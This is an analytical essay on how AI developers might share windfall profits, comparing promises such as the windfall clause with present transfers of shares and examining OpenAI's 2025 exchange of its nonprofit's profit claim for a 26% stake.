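# Sharing AI Wealth by Transferring Assets Now or by Promising Future Windfalls

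## Promises and transfers, and what can go wrong with each

A few companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that could do most of the work people are now paid to do. If one of them succeeds well ahead of the others, it might earn more than any company in history. Such extremely large profits from advanced AI are called an AI windfall, and since about 2019 researchers and some of the developers themselves have looked for ways to share one with people who own no part of the successful company. Agreeing to share is easy today because nobody knows which developer will control the most advanced systems, or whether the profits will come at all, but it will be much harder for a company that already has the money.

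A developer can commit to sharing its wealth through a promise or a present transfer. Under a promise, it agrees to hand over money or assets later, and someone must still carry that out when the time comes. In a present transfer, it hands over shares or other assets now and no longer owns them. *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm* (Alchian and Woodward, 1988) draws the same distinction for commerce in general. An exchange passes property from one owner to another with no promise left over, while a contract is a promise of future performance. The windfall clause proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is a promise, a binding commitment to donate a share of profits above a very high threshold. The shares that OpenAI's nonprofit took in October 2025 in place of a claim on future profits are a transfer. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), put their value at about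 $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*.

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a right to part of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually a vote. A foundation is an organisation that holds money or property for a charitable purpose and has no owners. In a trust, a person or firm called the trustee holds property and must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. A creditor is anyone a company owes money to, including a charity whose promised payment is due.

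### The commitment problem

An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty with promises. Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion today and has one billion shares. It offers a foundation either 10% of each year's profits above $100 billion, or 50 million shares, which are 5% of the company and worth $20 billion. Its directors think there is a 1% chance that profits will ever reach $500 billion a year.

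To those directors, the promise looks almost free. At $500 billion of profit the firm would owe 10% of $400 billion, or $40 billion a year, but at odds of one in a hundred the expected cost is $400 million a year, far in the future. The firm gets goodwill, easier recruiting and perhaps gentler regulation immediately. If the $500 billion does come in, the firm will have long since used up the goodwill, and refusing to pay would save it $40 billion a year. Leike (2020), in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, made the same point about a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape a single year's payment, and the people in charge by then might not be the ones who signed. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since past some point the judge and the evidence decide the case. That is probably right about legal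 spending, but it is less reassuring about lobbying or moving the business elsewhere.

The promisor gains by agreeing now and gains again by refusing later. Everyone else can foresee the refusal, so they don't trust the promise. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models this as a game in which one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to honour that trust. If the second player does better by abusing trust, the first doesn't offer it, and both end up worse off than if the bargain had held. Even an honest developer gets no credit for its promise, because nobody believes it.

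A developer might keep its promise to protect its reputation. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, say that kings often repaid loans because they would want to borrow again. But kings fighting for survival cared little about future loans, and some major repudiations came when a ruler found a more plentiful source of funds. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. The Stuart kings were also bad debtors. Of the £111,891 that the Crown borrowed in 1604–05, nominally for one year, it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealth holders, to change its agreements. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold by 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now believed the Crown would pay.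 A developer with an AI windfall would have a very plentiful source of funds and little further need of anyone's good opinion. This evidence suggests that its reputation would restrain it least when the promise fell due.

Another remedy is to put something valuable at risk. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared this to the old practice of exchanging hostages. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he considered a buyer that wants a supplier to build equipment that is useless for any other customer. If the buyer agrees to forfeit something for canceling the order, the supplier can safely build the equipment and will charge less, so the buyer benefits from the commitment too. In Raub's game, the hostage must be worth more to the giver than the giver would gain by breaking the deal.

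A young AI company would struggle to meet that condition. In the example, the firm gains $40 billion a year by breaking its promise, and a $400 billion firm could not spare a large enough cash deposit today to outweigh that. Shares work better as a hostage because their price rises with the profits that make refusal tempting. If investors value the firm at 20 times its profits, it will be worth $10 trillion, and the 5% stake will be worth $500 billion. Losing that stake would deter the firm from skipping a year but not from stopping for good, since the payments are worth $800 billion at the same multiple.

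The keeper of a hostage might also contrive a breach in order to seize it. Williamson worried about this, and joked that a king with two equally beloved daughters should send the ugly one, whom the keeper would be less tempted to seize. The keeper might also accept a hostage the giver can bear to lose. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held the boy William Marshal and overestimated his worth to his father. A present transfer avoids both problems because the foundation keeps the shares whatever the firm does next.

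The closest historical parallel to such a transfer is the extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer citizens the vote because nobody would have believed a promise to redistribute later from people who kept all the power. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. A promise is enough when those years are frequent, because the rich have to keep paying, but when they are rare, the poor expect redistribution to stop as soon as the danger passes, and only the vote satisfies them. The public's leverage over AI developers may also be temporary, strong while the companies still need permits, customers and outside capital, but doubtful afterwards. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies a general rule from the theory of war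 to bargains between people and AI systems. When one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe that it will keep to the present deal after the balance of power has shifted. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats a similar problem as central to government, because a leader who has won power is tempted to deny costly debts to past supporters.

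*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between developers and finds that firms often gain by joining a windfall clause and rarely wish to withdraw, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. This is good evidence that firms might sign, but weaker evidence that a winner would pay, because a firm that knows its rivals' capabilities is in a different position from one that has beaten them and holds the money.

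### Five threats

Even a well-meaning developer may leave the foundation with nothing. A change of control puts the firm, or the part of it that earns the profits, under new owners. Dilution occurs when a company issues new shares to others, which reduces an existing holder's percentage of the company. Insider capture occurs when the people who run the foundation or the company use the foundation's assets or powers for their own benefit. Government seizure, or expropriation, occurs when a state takes private property, either openly or through measures with the same effect. Failure of enforcement occurs when the courts, registers and police that every contract and title depends on stop working, either everywhere or only against one firm too powerful to compel.

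The table shows what happens to the invented foundation in each of these cases. In all but the takeover, the firm earns $500 billion a year, pays all of it out to shareholders and has a market value of $10 trillion.

| What happens | Foundation with the promise | Foundation with 50 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | $40 billion a year | $25 billion a year |
| Change of control: before the windfall, a larger group buys the firm for $2 trillion and moves the AI business to another subsidiary | Nothing, because the firm that signed now earns less than $100 billion | $100 billion once, and no part of later profits |
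| Dilution: the firm issues another billion shares | $40 billion a year | $12.5 billion a year |
| Insider capture: the foundation's board favours the firm | $8 billion a year, after the board agrees to cut the rate from 10% to 2% | $250 billion once, after the board sells the shares back at half their value |
| Government seizure: the state takes the firm and all its shares | Whatever the state decides to honour | A claim to compensation, perhaps at an old and much lower price |
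| Failure of enforcement | Nothing, if the firm refuses | Nothing, if the firm stops paying dividends and ignores votes |

If nothing goes wrong, the two arrangements pay the same at $200 billion of profit, and the promise pays more above that. At $500 billion, the shares would pay $25 billion and the promise $40 billion, so the foundation should prefer the promise if the chance that the firm will pay is better than 62.5% (25 divided by 40). If dilution has halved the stake, that threshold falls to 31%. How much the foundation needs to trust the firm therefore depends partly on how many new shares the firm will sell in the meantime. The dilution row slightly understates the value of the shares, though, because a company usually sells new shares to pay for growth, and 2.5% of a larger firm may be worth more than 5% of a smaller one.

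The takeover affects the two foundations very differently. A well-drafted promise would bind the buyer and its other subsidiaries, but the drafter has to foresee the manoeuvre. The foundation that holds shares needs less foresight because the buyer has to pay for them, but it loses any later gains. Although its stake cost nothing, $100 billion would be a poor price if the stake would have been worth $500 billion a few years later.

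In the last two rows, the two arrangements hardly differ. Seizure turns the transfer back into a promise, now made by the state. A share also leaves the foundation partly dependent on the giver, because the share's value depends on directors who declare dividends and on courts that can make them treat shareholders fairly. Cash or land would free the foundation from the firm, but neither would grow with the firm's profits. Promises have a further weakness because, as *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* points out, nobody knows where or by whom the decisive systems will be built, so nobody can say for certain which country's law will govern a promise made today.

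### When the firm fails

All this assumes the firm prospers. If it goes bankrupt, the promise can be safer to hold. Lubben, in *The Overstated Absolute Priority Rule*, describes the basic order of payment in corporate bankruptcy. Secured creditors, who have a claim on particular assets such as buildings or chips, are paid first. Unsecured creditors are next, and shareholders get something only if money remains. Bargaining sometimes leaves shareholders with a little more than this order allows, though the departures have been small in large public companies.

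Suppose the invented firm makes $200 billion of profit in a single year and spends all of it on data centres. It owes the foundation 10% of the $100 billion above the threshold, which is $10 billion. Before it pays, a rival releases a much better system and the firm collapses. Its assets sell for $60 billion. Secured lenders take the $30 billion they are owed, and the remaining $30 billion goes to unsecured creditors, including the foundation, who are owed $60 billion in total. Each gets half of what it is owed, so the foundation recovers $5 billion. If the foundation had held shares instead of the promise, it would have recovered nothing.

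This advantage applies only to payments that have already fallen due. If a firm loses the AI race before its profits cross the threshold, it owes the foundation nothing, and the foundation has no claim as a creditor. Shares transferred to the foundation might be worthless too, although it could have sold some of them earlier.

The risk of backing the wrong developer is smaller if several developers transfer assets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Promises from every developer would also spread the risk, at a much lower cost, because only the successful developers would have to pay.

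Cost may determine what a company offers. In the example, the transfer takes $20 billion from shareholders today, while the promise has an expected cost of $400 million a year in the distant future. A board willing to sign the promise might refuse to give up 5% of the company and offer 0.5% instead. At $500 billion of annual profit, the smaller stake would bring in $2.5 billion a year, so the foundation would do better with the promise if the firm had more than a one-in-sixteen chance of keeping it.

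## How promises to share future AI profits work, and how they fail

The windfall clause makes promising as cheap as possible for firms. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it so that a firm would pay almost nothing unless it became more profitable than any company in history, and they hoped firms would sign while such profits still looked unlikely.

### What a signatory would owe

The clause is a contract between a firm and a distributor, the body that would receive the money and spend it for the public's benefit. A government or a university could sign, but the proposal focuses on private companies. A firm's annual payment depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with four brackets that work like income tax bands, where each rate applies only to the profits inside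 its bracket. The last column follows their example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Payment on $5 trillion of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
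| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because profits stop short of this bracket |
| Total | 9.8% of all profits | $488.12 billion |

When "The Windfall Clause" was published, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and the paper found no firm in history that would have reached the third. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its purpose is partly legal, since a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

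These thresholds are very high. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a developer with $500 billion of annual profit would owe 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. The hypothetical promise in the previous section would have raised ten times as much.

Measuring profits against the world economy also shrinks the payment if AI makes that economy grow faster. Suppose gross world product in 2060 is twice the forecast, at $536 trillion. The same $5 trillion of profit is then less than 1% of it, and the payment falls from $488 billion to about $45 billion. A smaller payment is arguably reasonable, because a firm of that size would dominate a richer world less. But a distributor that planned to support people who had lost their jobs to AI would get less than a tenth as much money in the future where AI had changed the most.

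O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute the windfall. They sketch a fund whose experts give grants to the most cost-effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a set of teams that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

### Why a company might sign, and why it should sign early

Directors of an American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a commitment to give away hundreds of billions of dollars would not breach that duty, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there let directors make reasonable gifts that may benefit the company, for instance through goodwill. To judge what is reasonable, they use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware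 case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

A windfall payment could exceed those percentages, but the argument is that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't make the original grant improper. A shareholder would also normally have three years from the signing to object, because Delaware courts treat later payments under a contract as results of the original decision, not as new wrongs. That period would probably end long before any windfall arrived.

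O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost by supposing that a firm has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay, which gives a total of $649 million. The usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. The higher figure is roughly two and a half times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. It would be a large charitable gift, but a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

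The figure depends heavily on the date and the odds. If the firm had a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. A board could hardly call that a small price for goodwill, and the legal argument would weaken along with the commercial one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm becomes less likely to sign as its prospects improve. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic was aiming to sell shares to the public at a $2 trillion valuation. At 20 times profits, that implies about $100 billion a year, which would only just reach the second bracket in a $100 trillion economy. The clause may therefore still be fairly cheap to sign, though much less so than in 2020.

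In 1946, Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried to buy political goodwill with a windfall. It had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb and feared nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The best argument for promises is that more firms may sign them. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with a fund that would take shares in AI companies immediately. The fund would get every firm used to sharing from the start, but fewer would agree to it because it would cost them all something now. A weak commitment from every developer could be worth more than a strong one from a few. How weak the commitment can be and still be worth more depends largely on the courts.

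### From breach to remedy

If a firm refused to pay, the distributor would sue as the other party to the contract. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gave nothing in return. Some states, including California and New York, also require that somebody has acted on the promise, for example by setting up the organisation that will receive the money. English courts require either something in exchange, which can be very small, or a formal document called a deed.

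The distributor has the easiest case against a firm that books an enormous profit and keeps it, because the accounts show what the firm owes. The case is much harder if the firm breaks the contract before the profits arrive, perhaps by selling the technology that would have earned them. Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, so the judge would have to put a value on the chance that the profits would have arrived. English judges ignore a chance that they regard as remote speculation.

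Suppose the lost payments would be worth $800 billion if the windfall came. The firm's own researchers privately put the odds of that at 30%, so fair compensation would be $240 billion. The distributor, which has never seen the researchers' work, convinces the judge only that the odds are 1%, and the firm pays $8 billion. Lawyers call a breach efficient when a party does better by breaking a contract and paying damages than by keeping it.

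In a comment on *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Will Greenman asked whether a court might value the promise as of the day the firm signed it. If so, a firm could wait for the windfall, break the contract and pay compensation based on how unlikely the windfall had seemed at signing. The author replied that English law compensates losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract, which ought to include windfall payments. That seems right for payments already due, but it doesn't help a judge value a windfall that hasn't happened yet.

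The distributor would prefer specific performance, a court order that the firm do what it promised. Courts give this order when money would be a poor substitute for what was promised, but a windfall clause promises money. An English court would also refuse if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party who had dealt with it honestly. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, by a law student, concludes that the lack of useful remedies could make the clause practically unenforceable under English law, and advises developers to choose another country's law.

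Delaware looks more promising. Flanagan, Partin and Jamal (2026), in *Del. Ruling Shows Power Of Postclose Governance Provisions*, describe a case about an earn-out, in which the buyer of a company pays the sellers more if the business later meets agreed targets. The games company Krafton had wrongfully dismissed the chief executive of a business it had bought. In March 2026 the court ordered his reinstatement and extended the earn-out period by the time he had been away. As with a windfall clause, one side of an earn-out controls whether the other's payment falls due. The court restored the conditions for earning the payment instead of estimating what it would have been. But it had a named person to reinstate and a fixed period to extend. A distributor whose developer had sold its best technology might have no remedy that simple to request.

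The parties could also try to agree on the remedy in advance. Aggarwal, Choi and Min argue in *Merger Remedies Unbound* (2025) that recent changes in Delaware law give companies very wide freedom to do this in merger agreements. A windfall clause is not a merger agreement, so its drafters could not assume they would have the same freedom.

### Emptying the promise before it falls due

A firm with good lawyers would try to avoid a breach by making sure that it never had profits to share. Paying dividends first would not work well, because the firm calculates what it owes from its profits before dividends, and Delaware companies can pay dividends only from what remains after counting their debts. Greenman suggested a subtler version in which the firm buys assets from its own shareholders at inflated prices, so that the money reaches them as a business cost. A court would probably see through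 this, because few shareholders own anything that could plausibly be worth such sums.

A clause that counts the profits of the whole corporate group can stop a firm from hiding them in a subsidiary, but ordinary spending is harder to police. A developer that puts its income into research, salaries and computing power can grow enormously while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using the firm's market value as the trigger for payment instead, since managers can't push that down without angering shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it earned none.

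The most serious gap concerns the sale of the AI business itself. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would gain nothing from a sale. Suppose the business is worth $9 trillion and two-thirds of that would go to the distributor. The sale price counts as profit, so two-thirds of it also goes to the distributor, and shareholders lose by accepting less than $9 trillion.

This works if the buyer is a stranger, but Greenman described a sale in which the buyer pays with its own shares and the seller passes those shares on to its shareholders as a dividend. The shareholders still own much of the business, through a company that never signed the clause. An official price that is far too low even helps them, because it reduces the profit on which the seller must pay. To win, the distributor would have to prove what the business was worth on the day of the transfer, when hardly anyone outside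 the firm believed it was worth that much. If the buyer had acted honestly, an English court would not take the business back.

American law gives some protection because it reads a duty of good faith into contracts, so a firm may not deliberately defeat the purpose of its own agreement. English judges are reluctant to do the same. *England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that the Court of Appeal had considered an explicit good-faith clause only once in the previous decade, and had read it narrowly. It recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, banning particular manoeuvres, and requiring notice before the firm transfers technology in exchange for shares. With a day's warning, the distributor could ask a court to stop the transfer.

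It also points out a less obvious way for developers to escape their promises. If every developer signed the clauses and advertised having done so, Britain's competition regulator might treat the clauses as illegal coordination, which would make them void. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, but a developer with a windfall might gladly pay that to be free of the clause for good. The author thinks such a ruling is unlikely because it would require two doubtful legal findings in a row.

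### Paying in shares

A clause could require the firm to issue shares to the distributor, instead of paying cash, once profits passed the threshold. This might be easier to enforce, because English courts regard some shares as unique. Money is not an adequate substitute for such shares, so a court can order the firm to issue them, a remedy called specific performance. Anyone can buy ordinary shares in a listed company, so the clause would have to promise a special class that nobody could get elsewhere.

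Creating a new class of shares usually requires the consent of existing shareholders. In England the default rule is a 75% majority, and in Delaware the company must amend its charter, which also requires a shareholder vote. Shareholders would be much more likely to agree while the windfall was remote, so a careful distributor would insist on holding the vote at signing. At Google DeepMind the vote would be a formality, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it.

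O'Keefe and colleagues favour shares for another reason. Investors may avoid a company that has promised away part of its best possible outcome, and a clause payable in shares would let the company offer new investors a special class with a prior claim on the windfall. That would make it easier to raise money, but it would also let the firm promise the same profits to somebody else first. The clause would need a limit on how much could rank ahead of the distributor. And until the firm issues the shares, the distributor still has only a promise. (Later sections deal with irrevocable gifts of shares and with securities that pay out only if growth is explosive.)

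### Would the leading firm stay in?

These difficulties would matter less if the leading developer had its own reasons to keep the clause, and a race model by Bova and colleagues suggests that it might. Each firm in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

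In the main example, two firms have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

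Now suppose the winner must donate its whole prize, and both firms value this outcome at 0.6 because they care somewhat about the good causes. Winning and losing are then worth the same, so neither firm has a reason to cut corners, and the winner chooses full safety. Before the firms know who is ahead, each has an expected payoff of 0.58 without the clause and 0.60 with it, so both sign. The benefit grows when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer, because those races are more dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every firm joins, so no firm can stay out and still benefit from the safety created by the others' commitments.

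Bova and colleagues accept that once the firms learn who is ahead, the leader would like a weaker clause. Under their formulas, the leader in this example would often prefer no clause at all. On average, the clause lowers the winner's payoff from 0.77 to 0.60 and raises the loser's from 0.39 to 0.60. Before the race, the firms therefore benefit from the clause only because they might lose, and a firm that discovers it is well ahead no longer needs that insurance.

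| Leader's advantage in capability | Share of races | What the leader prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 28% | The full pledge to no clause at all |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 16% | No clause to the full pledge, but a weaker pledge to either |
| More than 0.5 | 56% | No clause |

When there are more firms, or they are more evenly matched, large leads are rarer and the leader has more reason to stay in the clause. The model's case for a windfall clause is therefore strongest in a close race. A leader is also less likely to try to escape a moderate pledge, which suggests that firms should agree on one. With a lead of 0.25, for example, a pledge of 62.5% of the prize is enough to make full safety the leader's best choice. The leader's payoff is then 0.75, compared with 0.60 under the full pledge and 0.50 with no clause.

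### Founders' pledges

Founders can promise part of their own fortunes even if their companies promise nothing. All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion together. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, discussed the pledge in an essay that month. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he criticized many rich people in technology for a "cynical and nihilistic" attitude that philanthropy is fraudulent or useless.

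By August, Fore put Amodei's wealth at $15.5 billion. Eighty percent of that is $12.4 billion, up from about $3 billion in January. He could have given away the entire January amount in the meantime and still had more than $9 billion left to give. A percentage pledge has the advantage of growing with the windfall, as a block of shares would, but a founder whose company is quickly gaining value can give generously every year and still fall further behind on the pledge.

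The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is a similar case. Its signers are billionaires who say they will give away more than half of their wealth. The pledge is not legally binding, so nobody can sue living signers for delaying. They may leave the giving to their wills, and many are richer today than when they signed because their fortunes have grown faster than their donations. Most still have time to keep their word, but after more than fifteen years the pledge offers little evidence that billionaires carry out such promises.

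Promises with a definite date and amount are easier to check. When Google prepared to go public in 2004, it said it would devote a small share of its equity and profits, about 1%, to charitable work. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through only a year later. The Founders Pledge, a separate scheme for technology entrepreneurs, binds its members to give a chosen percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Founders therefore owe the money when they have the cash to pay it, but a founder who never sells owes nothing.

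Anthropic's founders could make their pledge much more credible by signing a contract of this kind with a charity willing to enforce it. Some employees have also committed shares, and the company says it will match their donations. Even if kept in full, these pledges cover only founders' and employees' shares, while a windfall clause would draw on the profits of every shareholder, including outside investors.

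## OpenAI's exchange of future profits for shares in 2025

From 2019, everyone who invested in OpenAI, including outside investors, agreed to a binding cap on their returns. Any profit above those caps belonged to a charity, the OpenAI nonprofit. The nonprofit exchanged this claim for shares in October 2025, before receiving any money from it.

### The cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, so OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, set at 100 for the first investors, and the nonprofit owned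 everything beyond that. The University of Michigan invested $20 million in those early years, and Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* reports that the university expects a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion.

OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year was not part of the 100-times round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for roughly seven times as much, which is consistent with Altman's description.

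On paper, a right to everything above the caps was far more generous than the windfall clause, which had a top rate of 50%. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. It also barred board members with a financial stake from voting on payouts and other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

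### From a claim to a shareholding

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that the new investors could demand their money back with 9% interest unless the company changed its structure within two years. That December, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to restructure, explaining that investors willing to supply so much capital "need conventional equity". The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. It would run the business without the nonprofit, which would take some of the shares and spend its money on health care, education and science.

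A charity may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, so someone had to value the nonprofit's claim on profits that OpenAI might never make. The publication Transformer found that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Press reports put the likely offer at $30 billion to $40 billion.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explains how both sides could gain from such a deal. Suppose the company is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and $100 billion without it. A new company could buy it by giving the nonprofit 40% of its own shares, worth $40 billion. The nonprofit would gain $10 billion, and the other owners would gain much more. Early in 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, offered the nonprofit $97.4 billion, which made $40 billion harder to defend as a fair price.

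The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit on the public's behalf. After talks with both, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that the company would still remove the profit caps. Altman, who called the change "not a sale", wrote that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

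OpenAI completed its exchange of future profits for shares on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own 47%. At the company's valuation of about $500 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and a special class of stock that lets it appoint the company's directors.

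Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and other campaigners, compares the three arrangements. The table summarizes the parts of that comparison on money and control.

| Arrangement | Nonprofit's financial claim | Nonprofit's control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Management of the whole company |
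| Plan of December 2024 | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company | Only the powers of a minority shareholder |
| Outcome of October 2025 | 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion, plus the warrant | Power to appoint and remove directors, and to block decisions on safety and security |

The range in the middle row reflects two valuations, $340 billion and $157 billion. Transformer had reported a higher offer, $37.5 billion, which was already 24% of the company at the lower valuation. The year of negotiation may therefore have added little to the nonprofit's percentage, but it let the nonprofit keep much of the control it had been about to sell.

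### What the nonprofit exchanged

Which claim is worth more depends on how valuable the company becomes. Let *C* be the most that all the capped investors and employees could ever receive, and *V* what the company turns out to be worth. The old claim was worth roughly *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. The new one is worth 0.26*V*. They are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which means *V* = *C*/0.74, and above that value the old claim is worth more. If *C* is $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the two claims are worth the following amounts.

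| Value of the company | Old claim | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The exchange will leave the nonprofit with more money if OpenAI merely does well, but much less if there is an AI windfall. That is an odd trade for a charity whose claim on future profits was intended as a way to share that windfall.

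Experts could disagree widely about the price because the old claim's value depended on the chance that the company would become worth far more. If everyone were sure that the company would stay at $500 billion, the old claim would be worthless. Suppose instead that investors value the company at $500 billion because they see a 4% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion, and expect about $104 billion otherwise. The old claim then has an expected value of 4% of $9 trillion, or $360 billion, almost three times the value of the shares, despite a 96% chance of paying nothing. The shares have a higher expected value only if the nonprofit sees less than a 36% chance that the company would honour the old claim. A charity might also reasonably accept a lower expected value to avoid a 96% chance of getting nothing.

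*C* is unknown because OpenAI never disclosed all the caps. The first round raised just over $100 million, and a cap of 100 times that amount is more than $10 billion. Microsoft's target adds $92 billion, and later investors and employees also had claims. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated the total at about $272 billion. If he is right, the old claim and the shares would be worth the same at a company value of $368 billion, well below OpenAI's valuation on the day of the exchange. At $500 billion, the old claim would have been worth $228 billion and the shares $130 billion.

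The caps may also have been rising, which would reduce the value of a claim to profits above them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would grow by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI has not acknowledged. At that rate, $1 trillion of unpaid capped claims would become $7.4 trillion after eleven years. Even if OpenAI were then worth $10 trillion, the old claim to everything above the caps would be worth slightly less than 26% of the shares.

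Other omissions matter less. The nonprofit's earlier stake of about 2% might have been worth $10 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. New fundraising would have reduced either claim, because issuing new shares dilutes the 26% and adding capped investors would have increased *C*. The warrant should pay something if the company reaches $10 trillion, but it would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26% to 90% to match the old claim in the table.

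### The dispute over fairness

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged the exchange most harshly. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He argued that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where it earns over $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit had a claim to nearly all of the profits there. He cited a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that after a great success "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's view that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares.

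Levine's estimate can be used to check these figures. With $272 billion of capped claims, the nonprofit loses $250 billion if the company is worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is worth about $1.04 trillion. Neither valuation is far-fetched, since the company was considering a public listing at $1 trillion. But a $500 billion loss could not have reflected market prices in October 2025, because the claim the nonprofit gave up would have had to be worth $630 billion when the whole company was worth $500 billion.

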